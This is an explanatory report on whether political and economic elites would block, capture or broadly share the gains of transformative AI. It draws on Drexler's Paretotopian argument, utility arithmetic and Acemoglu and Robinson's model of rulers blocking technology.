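# Would elites allow transformative AI and share its gains?

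## The question and the argument in outline

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most or all economically valuable work, with effects on output at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it slightly more strictly, as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people do. Nobody has built such a system. The three economists expect that one would speed up growth, and that a narrow group would collect most of the gains unless governments stepped in.

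People who already hold power may be able to stop transformative AI or, if it comes, decide who profits. One argument holds that it is in their own interest to allow it and let nearly everyone gain, because the economy would grow so much that even a modest share would be worth more than what they have now. An early statement of this argument is *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk by the engineer Eric Drexler about how a thousandfold growth in resources would affect the motive for fighting over them.

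The question assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, because otherwise no human elite would have any gains to share or keep.

### Three courses

Blocking means using power to prevent or seriously delay a technology in order to protect one's own position. For example, every licensed profession in a country might obtain a law reserving its work for humans, and the government might refuse permits for data centres because it fears how unemployed voters would react. Output in that country would then grow at about the same pace as it does now.

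California offers a weak example of the professional half of this picture. In August 2026 its legislature passed a bill under which attorneys must not "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom later signed a batch of AI laws that included limits on its use in legal practice, as Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* records. The bill let lawyers use AI if they checked its output and told the court about it, and accuracy is a good reason for such a rule. So the case illustrates the legal form that blocking could take, but it is poor evidence of the motive. Blocking is defined partly by motive, so a government that delays AI to stay in office is blocking, but one that delays it for fear of an accident is not. It can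 be hard to tell from outside which motive a government has.

Capture means allowing a technology while keeping most of its gains, or the power it confers, for a small group. In the AI scenario, a few companies own the models and the data centres and robots that run them. Total output is many times today's. Wages have collapsed because a machine does nearly any job for less, and most people live on a small allowance that the owners, or a government that depends on them, can cut.

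Elites could capture the gains from transformative AI without conspiring to do so. Growiec and colleagues point out that labour is spread across a population, since everyone has one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on to their children. They cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. If income comes to flow from shares and machines instead of work, a small group ends up with most of it by default.

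The remaining option is for elites to allow the technology and accept a broadly shared outcome, in which nearly everyone is much better off than today, whether or not wealth is equal. For example, every citizen might hold a stake in the AI economy that pays a dividend which alone exceeds a good salary of the 2020s.

Companies and politicians have begun to outline arrangements of this kind. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX to every child in America, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that six large AI companies give the US government 5% of their stock. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, values that stake at about $800 billion and also discusses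 a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take 50%. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, wants ordinary people to own a share of the global economy's profits.

Some of these gifts are tiny at current prices. Musk's, for example, comes to about $148 a child. The companies also have not decided who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The gifts show how sharing might work, but at a scale far below what the definition requires.

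### Who the elites are

In this report, an elite is any group with enough political or economic power to affect whether a technology is developed or who gains from it. Its members need not have special merit or even high incomes. Four kinds of elite matter here.

Owners and heads of AI companies are the obvious elite group. Anthropic's seven founders had a combined wealth of $166 billion after its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. Each has an economic stake of about 1.3%, or roughly 9% together, but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes. The AI industry also spent about $79 million across 68 congressional contests in the 2026 midterm elections, according to two groups that campaign against its influence, cited in Common Dreams' *Public Warning*.

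Elites also include other holders of large fortunes. Basu cites the World Inequality Report 2026, according to which the richest 0.001% of people hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity. These people may not share the interests of AI founders, or each other's. An AI economy might multiply the value of one fortune and wipe out another, depending on the assets in each.

Heads of government and of the security services can license AI, tax it, seize it or forbid it. They mainly stand to lose office and command, and an extra billion dollars wouldn't obviously make up for that. Drexler had them in mind when he said a workable policy should seem acceptable to the US military and the Communist Party of China as well as to billionaires, while making the rural poor well off.

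The least glamorous groups on the list are the professions and industries that AI would displace. A hospital call handler has no power over the course of AI, but a bar association or a union federation with friends in the state legislature has some. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* describes how union leaders gathered in San Francisco before Labor Day in 2026 to press Newsom to sign nine bills on AI at work. Their demands included a rule that no machine may fire or discipline a worker. A small group at a separate "Stop AI" rally called for an outright halt. Unions and professional bodies may find plenty of allies. The Los Angeles Times cites a Pew survey from June in which 71% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, and 5% expected more.

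### Better off than what?

Everyone can gain from a new technology and still end up unequal. For example, in a hypothetical country of 100 people, one person has an income of $1 million a year and the other 99 have $20,000 each, for a total of $2.98 million. A new technology would multiply that total by ten, to $29.8 million. The surplus is the extra $26.82 million of output that exists only if the technology goes ahead.

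| | The rich person | Each of the other 99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, or with the technology blocked | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 50 to 1 |
| Broad sharing | $19,900,000 | $100,000 | 199 to 1 |
| Capture | $28,810,000 | $10,000 | 2,881 to 1 |

Under broad sharing, everybody has at least five times as much as before, and the gap between rich and poor is about four times as wide. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In Drexler's more colourful version, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft.

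The capture case in the table produces the same total, but 99 people lose half their income. This is only a potential Pareto improvement, because the winner could restore the others' original incomes for $990,000, or 3.4% of the new income, but doesn't. A forecast that AI will raise total output establishes only a potential Pareto improvement.

The loser can also be the rich person. Suppose the original $1 million came from a business that the technology destroys, leaving its owner with $200,000. The other 99 people now have almost $299,000 each. They could more than make up the owner's loss by each giving a little over $8,000. This would be a buyout, meaning a payment or lasting stake given to a party so that it stops opposing a change.

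Whether they have to pay depends on the owner's fallback, which is what a party gets if no bargain is made. An owner who can veto the technology has a fallback of $1 million, today's income, and will refuse any deal worth less. Without the veto, the fallback drops to $200,000, so a much smaller offer is enough. The 99 can also hold out for a good share while they have leverage (labour, votes or taxes they can withhold, or a revolt they can threaten). Without it, their fallback under capture is $10,000, and an offer of $12,000 beats that while leaving them far poorer than they are today. So a bargain that beats every party's fallback may still not be broadly shared, which requires nearly everyone to end up comfortably better off than today.

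Income is also a rough measure of welfare. Most people get less from their second ten million dollars than from their first, which economists call diminishing returns to wealth. Some people also care about rank. If the rich person went from $1 million to $3 million while everyone else rose to about $270,000, all 100 would be richer, but the ratio at the top would fall from 50 to 11, and someone who cares mainly about standing above the neighbours might count that as a loss. This kind of status is a positional good, which people value for their place relative to others, so growth cannot give everyone more of it. A later essay with the same title as Drexler's talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, calls an outcome "Paretotopian" when almost everyone is better off than at present and almost no one is worse off. The essay allows for large differences in wealth and concedes that the value some people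 place on power over others remains a problem.

### The four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that elites have reason to allow transformative AI and share its gains runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI would multiply total output.
2. Elites would be better off in a future where they permit the technology and share its gains than they are today.
3. Taking nearly everything would add little to what a fair share gives them, and trying to take it would be risky.
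4. Elites and everyone else can strike a bargain to this effect and keep it.

"Fair" in premise 3 has little moral content. It means a division that the other parties find reasonable enough not to fight over. Premise 2 compares the shared future with the present, so it bears on whether elites would block transformative AI, while premise 3 compares the shared future with an attempt to take everything. Premise 4 concerns whether the shared future is achievable, since an outcome that everybody prefers is of no use if nobody can be trusted to deliver it.

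Someone who expects elites to block AI can accept that it would multiply output and still dispute premise 2. A president may prefer keeping office in a poorer country to losing it in a richer one. This is roughly the idea behind the political replacement effect, the tendency of rulers to resist a beneficial change because it makes them more likely to lose power. Members of a profession may feel the same about their standing. Some blockers would instead dispute premise 4, because they would gain if they received the promised compensation but don't believe it will arrive.

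Someone who expects capture accepts that elites will allow the technology, and can also accept premise 2. They may deny premise 3, on the grounds that the last 90% of the wealth brings control over other people, which some elites strongly want, or that seizing it stops being dangerous once the public has no leverage left. Or they may deny premise 4, because even if every elite would sign a fair bargain today, the side that owns the machines could break it later. For example, Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their personal stakes in the company to philanthropy, but Sloan notes that the company's own prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders may keep their pledges, but only goodwill holds them to it.

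Timing makes this worse. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* raises the possibility that governments will have the political will to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, only after labour markets collapse, when the people who need the money can no longer bargain over its size or permanence. The counterargument to all this is the political Coase theorem, which holds that without obstacles to bargaining, politics reaches the most productive policy whoever holds power. Premise 4 in effect assumes that the obstacles are small enough for this result to hold.

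Even if all four premises hold, they support only the claim that sharing would be in elites' interest. For elites to share, they would also have to see the option in time, believe in growth on a scale that nobody has lived through, and act on that belief before somebody else acts on a more pessimistic one. Drexler did not assume they would. In a 2018 talk, he said that the facts his argument rested on were outside what policymakers could seriously discuss, and he spent much of the talk on how to change that.

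Whether elites deserve to be paid is a separate question. Common Dreams reports that Igor Volsky, who directs the campaign Tax the Greedy Billionaires, wants a wealth tax strong enough to shrink billionaires' fortunes as well as raise revenue. Someone with that aim could accept every premise of the argument and still find the bargain repugnant. In the country of 100 people, $8,000 apiece might be an excellent price for ending the owner's resistance, but if the owner's business was a racket, the money would still go to someone who didn't deserve it.

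## What elites would gain from a much larger economy

Diminishing returns to wealth are the main reason to think elites might settle for a share of a transformed economy. Eric Drexler illustrated this reasoning with a few diagrams in his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and returned to it in his 2024 essay of the same title. He starts with two parties, which could be people, companies or countries, dividing a fixed stock of resources.

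### Two parties and a growing pie

Suppose A and B each own half of a fixed stock of resources, so anything A gains has to come from B. Drexler measures how much resources are worth to their owner (economists call this utility) by their logarithm, so every doubling counts the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A and B are still in conflict under this measure, because A gains by taking more even when B loses much more. If A's share rises from half to 90%, A's utility rises by 0.59 (using natural logarithms) and B's falls by 1.61.

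If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each party 0.75, so both can gain. However, A would do much better by taking 90%, which would leave B with 0.15, less than a third of what B had at the start. Drexler points out that even this expansion is large by the standards of ordinary politics. At the 3.5% a year he gives for world growth, it would take about 12 years.

In the last version the total grows a thousandfold, and an even split gives each party 500. If A takes 90%, B still has 100, or 200 times the original holding. For A, having 90% instead of half is still worth 0.59. But an even split now gives A 6.91 of the 7.50 it would gain by taking 90%, without a fight. In the talk Drexler summed up the case against trying for the rest as "greed brings risk". A grab creates a conflict that a reasonable offer would have avoided, and A could lose.

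### How good the odds would have to be

Drexler didn't say how large the risk must be, so the odds here are an added illustration using his two parties. A can accept half of the new total or try for 90%, and a failed attempt returns A to today's half unit. If the total grows by a factor of N and utility is logarithmic, accepting half gives A ln(N) more utility than failing, and winning 90% gives A ln(1.8N) more. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds ln(N)/ln(1.8N).

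If resources grew to 1.5 times today's level, a party would fight rather than accept half if its chance of winning were above about 41% (0.405/0.993). At 1,000 times today's level, that threshold rises to about 92% (6.91/7.50). A party with a 60% chance of winning would therefore fight over the smaller expansion but accept half of the larger one.

The answer depends heavily on what A wants and how much A would lose by failing. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which trying for 90% is worthwhile.

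| A's aims and the cost of failure | 1.5 times today | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of own wealth; failure returns A to today's holding | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| Log of own wealth; failure leaves A a tenth of today's holding | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| Log of own wealth; failure leaves A a tenth of the new total | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Own wealth, with no diminishing returns; failure returns A to today's holding | 29% | 53% | 56% |
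| Half log of own wealth, half log of the ratio to B's; failure returns both to today's holdings | 13% | 45% | 71% |

If A would lose most of what it has in a failed grab, it needs very good odds of success to try one, even when the economy has barely grown. Nuclear weapons have this effect even without AI. Some of the restraint that Drexler attributes to abundance might therefore be ordinary deterrence.

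The third row supports the argument less well. If the loser still ends up with a tenth of the new total, the size of the expansion makes no difference, because logarithmic utility depends only on ratios, and the ratios between 10%, 50% and 90% are the same however large the total is. A thousandfold expansion restrains A only if failing means missing out on the expansion. A company that bids for dominance in AI does not face that risk if it would still be very rich as the runner-up.

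Drexler partly answers this in his essay's notes. He observes that someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, though the two gains are equal under logarithmic utility. If so, utility levels off faster as wealth grows than he assumes in his diagrams. For example, if utility were minus one divided by wealth, the 73% in the table would become 90%.

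B's behaviour also matters, because a grab by A is risky only if B resists. After a 50% expansion, a grab leaves B poorer than before, so B has a strong reason to fight. After a thousandfold expansion, B is 200 times richer even if A takes 90%. The diminishing returns that make A content with half also make B willing to accept a tenth. If B could fight for an even split but would fall back to half a unit after losing, fighting would be worthwhile only if B had more than a 77% chance of winning.

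*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to great powers. In its example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Whoever gains a decisive lead would control 10,000 and the other side would drop to 1, while a deal would give them 5,000 each. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so the deal is far better for both. Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

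When the odds are more lopsided, a deal is still possible, but it can be very unequal. By the same arithmetic, a country with a 95% chance of winning would insist on at least 6,300 units. Its rival would accept anything above about 1.6, which is much less than it has today. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that the expected benefit of a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, so both sides should want to settle early.

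### Health, longer life and safety

Elites could also gain things that money can't buy today. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think it plausible that, soon after the arrival of machines that greatly exceed human abilities and can do nearly all research, technology would stop biological ageing from limiting how long people live. A 75-year-old billionaire who blocks AI might therefore give up centuries of life as well as money.

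This could make some elites impatient. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who care a great deal about their own survival will want AI to arrive in time to save them. But its arrival may be dangerous, so people who put little weight on the distant future might prefer to postpone it until they are close to death. An ailing ruler of 80 might therefore want AI sooner than a healthy ruler of 50, even if both expect the same benefits.

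Longer life gives elites a good reason to allow AI but a weaker reason to share its gains, since they would get the medicine even if they kept the gains for themselves. Still, sharing medical knowledge takes little away from the people who already have it. Drexler cites such goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, as another reason conflict would become less attractive.

People may also value safety more as they get richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites theoretical arguments that they will give up a growing share of their wealth to avoid catastrophic losses and to live longer. This supports premise 3, because an owner who expects to live for centuries has a lot to lose in a war over the last 40% of the economy. But the same caution could turn elites against AI altogether. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the well-off also have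 a motive to veto AI because they may have more to lose if it displaces them, and they can't fully insure against that loss.

### When generosity is cheap

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare and other services. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, a 5% levy on an elite whose wealth had also grown fiftyfold would cancel only about 1.3% of the utility it had gained.

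Such a large surplus also makes wasteful redistribution tolerable. *Hedging the Singularity* models transfers that lose part of their value before reaching households. These losses cancel much of the benefit in the paper's baseline case, where growth is modest. With tenfold growth, households still gain a great deal, even though AI displaces far more labour.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world the most important thing is to make sure generosity isn't zero. If a country were rich enough, 0.1% of its output could give everybody else an excellent quality of life, and it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They call this standard "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

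One example is a planner who cares mostly about people who like cheap meat and very slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming in a poor society but ends it in a sufficiently rich one, where even slight concern for animals is enough reason to do so. An elite with a similarly slight concern for the public might behave the same way.

However, this only works if cost is the main objection. The authors restrict the principle to aims that have some support and "no direct opposition". A miser who dislikes paying for other people's comfort might pay when it costs almost nothing, but someone who doesn't want other people to be comfortable won't.

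They also give a selfish reason for sharing. Nobody knows for certain who will build advanced AI or where, and the upheaval could ruin people who are rich today. Even someone with a well-diversified fortune might be overtaken by an upstart who made one enormous bet. Since most people are averse to that kind of risk, it would make sense for them to agree in advance to share some of the winnings, much as homeowners insure against fire. People who feel sure of winning have less incentive to agree.

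Bostrom and colleagues describe what would be desirable, though, and don't predict that anyone will do it. Part of their case for universal benefits is moral. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be exposed to any extinction risk it creates, so in fairness she should receive some of the benefits. Elites could agree that sharing would cost them little and still feel no obligation to share.

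### Rank and power

Growth offers nothing to someone who cares only about being ahead of others. Suppose A values only the ratio of its wealth to B's, and a failed attempt to seize 90% of their combined wealth would return both to today's equal holdings. A then has nothing to lose and will try to seize the 90% however low its chance of success.

Few people are quite like that. If A cares equally about wealth and about the ratio, as in the last row of the table, a grab needs a 13% chance of success to be worthwhile after the small expansion and a 71% chance after the large one. So a larger economy can restrain people who care moderately about status. Drexler argues in the essay that growth reduces the problem of rank "to some degree", because everybody can have a high standard of living even when wealth ratios are very unequal.

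This reply works best for elites who are already on top and want to keep their lead. It doesn't work for an ambitious second-in-command, or for two rivals who each insist on being first. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for life after transformative AI, goes further and treats the contest for status as unaffected by abundance.

Power over other people is harder still. Some want it for protection. A government may try to dominate its neighbours because it fears what they would do with their own armies, and the neighbours arm themselves for the same reason. Drexler suggested that weapons and monitoring systems useful only for defence could break this cycle. If they worked, a party could be safe next to a much richer one. He admits that the idea needs more investigation. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists effective defence of this kind among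 the key assumptions of his approach, because cooperation would fail if parties could win by attacking those who cooperate.

Other people enjoy commanding others. Good defences would make that harder, because people who are rich and can't be threatened have no reason to obey. Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people get diminishing returns from power too. Most would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That seems right for typical people, but many heads of government have spent decades accepting worse odds for the chance to rule others. Drexler concedes this problem, and his diagrams don't solve it.

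### Wants without a ceiling

Diminishing returns also don't apply to people whose aims have no natural limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives strange but coherent examples. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own as many galaxies as possible, like a stamp collector. An ideology can work the same way if its followers always want more of the universe devoted to it. Economists call such preferences linear, because the last unit of resources is worth as much as the first.

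If A has linear preferences, the required odds in the table rise from 29% to 56% and stay there however large the economy gets. In Forethought's example of the two great powers, a country with linear preferences would value an even gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would narrowly prefer the gamble to the guaranteed 5,000.

Two parties that value resources linearly can still gain by avoiding the losses of a fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that each side's share in a compromise would depend on its chance of winning an all-or-nothing struggle. An elite with a 90% chance would then accept no less than about a 90% share.

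Even if an elite took 90% of an economy a thousand times larger, everyone else could still be very well off. The remaining 10% would be 100 times the current world economy. At the 2017 average of about $17,000 a head, that would be $1.7 million a year for each person. An elite that already had 90% would need about a 90% chance of winning to justify a fight for the rest. So linear preferences threaten an equal division more than they threaten a broadly shared outcome.

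But such an elite never stops wanting the remaining tenth. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that trade with actors whose wants are unlimited works while there are spare resources. Eventually these actors demand the resources that other people are using, possibly including the space those people live in, and there is nothing left to trade.

Abundance may even create more people of this kind. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the concern that once people have satisfied the wants that can be satisfied, they will be left with the ones that can't. A tycoon of the 2020s may care mostly about comfort, health and family, and only a little about galaxies. If he became a million times richer, he would spend the extra money on galaxies. Forethought points out that a bargain made today could give him most of what he wants with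 few resources, whereas he would be much harder to satisfy after the boom.

### What the rich do with their money now

How much billionaires give away today is weak evidence of how quickly the wants of the rich run out. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that wealth would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought also finds very little correlation between how rich people are and what proportion they give, which it takes as a weak sign that far greater wealth wouldn't lead people to give a larger share.

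The inference is weak partly because giving is an indirect measure of satisfaction. A billionaire who gives away 6% could be spending the rest on himself, which would mean his wants haven't run out. He could also be reinvesting it to keep control of a company, and he may have all the comfort he wants but still want power. A larger economy might win over the first kind of person but not the second.

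If a small group received nearly all the income in an economy 75 times the size of today's and kept giving at the present rate of 6%, its donations would exceed the 5% needed to fund the $40,000 income described by Bostrom and colleagues. But the money would have to go to everyone, and donors might choose other causes.

### One large step or many small ones

In the notes to the essay, Drexler says his argument holds only if the people in charge face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion. A series of small decisions would have a different result, even if it added up to the same expansion.

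The earlier arithmetic shows why. A thousandfold expansion equals about seventeen consecutive expansions of 50%. A party with a 60% chance of winning any fight would accept half if it saw the whole expansion coming, because trying to seize everything would be worthwhile only with a 92% chance of winning. If it looked only one step ahead and started each step from an even split, a 41% chance would be enough, so it would fight every time.

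Transformative AI might well arrive in steps. A company could automate its programming one year, automate its research a few years later, and then build its first fully robotic factory. At each stage, its directors would be arguing about the next contract or funding round. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly suggests that leaders might cooperate if they "knew what was coming", because they might then care more about growing the pie than about their slice.

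Expecting abundance can also intensify competition among elites. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position just before abundance arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes how such a scramble could start. In its model, AI replaces all human labour, and each household receives AI labour according to its relative wealth on the day the technology is invented. If the allocation is proportional, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. If the allocation favours the richest more than proportionally, small differences in wealth between them lead to large differences in AI labour, and competition at the top intensifies. Even an owner with no interest in status would then have a practical reason to become richer than the other owners before that day.

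## When rulers block new technology and when they allow it

Scrambling to get rich before AI arrives makes sense only for people who expect to keep their wealth afterwards. A ruler who expects to lose office has a reason to block the technology instead, even if it would make the country far richer. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who study how politics affects economic growth, developed an influential theory of when rulers block new technology. They were thinking of nineteenth-century factories and railways, and some of their assumptions don't hold for AI.

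### Losing money and losing power

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) divides the people who lose from a new technology into economic losers, whose income falls, and political losers, whose hold on government weakens. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the political losers are the ones who block the technology, and they find relatively few cases in which economic losers held up a major change. The Luddites, for instance, were skilled weavers who failed to stop the machines that took their work.

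Many people who would lose income from a new technology are too weak to block it. A group strong enough to block it is probably also strong enough to tax it, and may earn more by doing so. Suppose a ruler owns his country's only textile mill, which earns him $100 million a year, and also collects $400 million a year in general taxes. A rival wants to open a better mill, which would put the ruler's mill out of business but could pay him $150 million a year in tax. If his office is safe, he should let the rival in, because he would then have $550 million a year instead of $500 million.

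Suppose the new mill brings a 10% risk that he loses office and all the income that comes with it. His expected income falls to $495 million, so he is better off blocking. He blocks mainly to protect the $400 million in general taxes that comes with office, not the income from his own mill. Without those taxes, he would accept the same 10% risk, since a 90% chance of $150 million is worth more than a certain $100 million.

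This argument works best for groups that can both block a technology and tax the gains from it. A bar association might persuade a legislature to reserve legal work for humans, but it can't tax the profits of AI companies. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such limits exist, though they think a group with enough influence to block could usually lobby for a share of the gains later. That is more plausible for a government than for a profession. If lawyers owe their influence to their fees, and lose those fees to AI, they will be political losers as well as economic ones, with little influence left when they ask for compensation.

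### How adoption can weaken a ruler

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, suggest several ways in which a valuable technology could make a ruler less safe and so create a political replacement effect. A ruler might expect the technology to make him safer, because people who get richer are usually happier with their government.

The new wealth may go to the ruler's rivals. Nineteenth-century industry enriched factory owners and merchants, who used their money to win political power from landowners. AI companies already spend heavily on American elections, and they would have far more to spend if they owned most of the economy.

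A new technology may also leave a ruler unsure where revolt is likely. For example, a king with 12 battalions knows that three of his 12 provinces are rebellious, so he sends four battalions to each of the three. If four battalions cut the risk of a successful revolt in a province to 5%, his total risk is about 14%. A new technology then changes which provinces gain and which lose, so any three might now be rebellious. He has to put one battalion in each province. If a single battalion leaves a 20% risk in each rebellious province, his total risk rises to about 49%, even though there are still only three rebellious provinces.

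Rulers are also suited to the conditions they rose under. A party leader may have spent 30 years learning to manage provincial bosses and generals. He may not be as good at managing the owners of data centres, and a challenger might be better.

### The model step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson built these ideas into a mathematical model, first published in a working paper with the same title (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002). Each round of the model goes as follows.

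1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Adoption itself costs nothing.
2. Chance determines how much output the country would lose by replacing him.
3. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to keep him.
4. If they replace him, the new ruler decides whether to adopt the technology. A new ruler always does.
5. Whoever is in power taxes the citizens as heavily as they can without driving them into untaxed work.

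A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on. The cost of replacing him, as a fraction of output, averages μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it. In either case, the actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of that average. It can be negative, for example if he is so incompetent that the country gains by removing him.

The number μ measures the ruler's incumbency advantage, or how hard the ruler is to remove. The number γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage adopting the new technology would erode.

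After adoption, the citizens already have the technology, so they remove the ruler only if doing so has a negative cost. He therefore survives with probability ½+μ. After blocking, a new ruler would also bring them the technology, which is worth α−1 times current output, so they remove him if the cost is lower than that. His chance of survival is then ½+γμ−(α−1). The ruler wants the highest expected income, so he adopts if

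αP[½+μ] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)].

P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. The left side is the ruler's chance of surviving if he adopts the technology, multiplied by the growth that adoption brings. The right side is his chance of surviving if he blocks it.

Suppose a technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and the ruler has a moderate incumbency advantage (μ = 0.2). If he adopts it, he has a 70% chance of survival, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.77 once the extra output is included. If adoption wouldn't erode his advantage (γ = 1), blocking would give him only a 60% chance, because the citizens would want a ruler who allows the technology, so he adopts it.

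At γ = 1.5, the ruler is equally safe either way and adopts for the extra income. Between 1.5 and 1.85, adopting is riskier than blocking, but the 10% gain is worth the risk. Above 1.85, the risk outweighs the gain and he blocks. From γ = 3 upwards, blocking makes him completely safe, so further increases in γ have no effect. He still blocks, because adopting is worth 0.77 to him and blocking is worth 1.

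The ruler would adopt the technology if it were more valuable. If α is above about 1.43, a 70% chance of staying in power with the technology is worth more than 1, so he adopts it even if blocking it would keep him in power for certain.

### Secure rulers, contested rulers and those in between

The ruler's incumbency advantage has a less obvious effect. The table again uses a 10% gain, with γ fixed at 3.

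| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.045 | 1.00 | Adopt |

The ruler in the top row has no advantage to protect because his rivals are as good as he is. If he refuses the technology, the citizens will probably choose someone who accepts it. The ruler in the bottom row is so secure that adoption carries only a 5% risk for him, and the extra income outweighs it. The ruler in the middle row has an advantage worth protecting but small enough to lose. With these numbers, a ruler blocks the technology if μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

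By this logic, a president in a close election might welcome AI because voters would punish a refusal, and a dictator without serious rivals might welcome it because he has little to fear. A government that controls the courts and the press but isn't sure of the army would be most likely to block it.

However, the contested ruler has a reason to adopt new technology in the model because everyone is assumed to gain from it. Each citizen produces more and keeps the same fraction after tax. Citizens who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich its owners might instead vote for a candidate who promises to stop it. Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so electoral competition could push an insecure president to block it.

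### Rents from office and an educated workforce

A ruler may also get benefits from office, which economists call rents, that don't grow with the economy. In nineteenth-century Russia, the landed elite lived partly off the labour of serfs, and better steam engines didn't increase that income. Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed rent of this kind to the model and find that it makes rulers more likely to block new technology, because they lose the whole rent if they lose power but don't get more of it if the economy grows.

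The effect can be large enough to change the ruler's decision. With the same 10% gain and incumbency advantage of 0.2, but with γ at 1.7, a ruler with no fixed rent would adopt. If he has a fixed rent, and values income in the next round at 90% of income now, he adopts only if his tax revenue is at least about 1.1 times the rent. He would therefore block if the rent brought in $100 million and taxes $90 million.

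Rulers are more likely to allow new technology when the workforce is educated. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that skills make people more productive in factories and offices but add little to the ruler's old rents. Doubling skill therefore doubles tax revenue, and the ruler in the example would switch from blocking the technology to adopting it. But he may not want to provide schools, because educated people can also organise against him more easily.

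Adding fixed rents also means that blocking can end. In the basic model, if one ruler finds it worthwhile to block, later rulers will too. With fixed rents, the economy still advances a little each time a new ruler takes over and adopts the technology, so tax revenue may eventually outgrow the rents. Rulers then stop blocking for good, although this may take a very long time.

Acemoglu and Robinson allow for rents that aren't money. For heads of government in the age of AI, the most important fixed rents might be command of an army, immunity from prosecution or the pleasure of being obeyed. Education would probably do less to discourage rulers from blocking new technology than it did in the factory age, since a skilled population adds little to output if machines do nearly all the work.

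### A thousandfold gain

On its face, the model strongly supports the argument that elites would allow transformative AI. If μ isn't negative, a ruler who adopts a new technology survives with a probability of at least ½. So any technology that at least doubles output is worth adopting, however much it erodes his advantage. A technology that multiplies output by 1,000 far exceeds that threshold.

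But the chance of survival stays at or above ½ only because Acemoglu and Robinson chose a range of costs that keeps the algebra simple. The model therefore doesn't include a ruler who is safe today and almost certain to fall after adoption. A negative μ doesn't add one, because blocking would then be even riskier than adopting. If such a ruler had a 5% chance of surviving AI, he would refuse tenfold growth, since 5% of ten is half of what he has now. He would accept thousandfold growth, since 5% of 1,000 is 50 times what he has now.

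The model also allows another expansion of the same size in every round. This is harmless if each expansion is 10%. But if each one is thousandfold and the ruler has a 50% chance of surviving it, the expected value of his future income is infinite unless he values a dollar next round at less than 0.2 cents now. So the formula wasn't designed for a single enormous jump.

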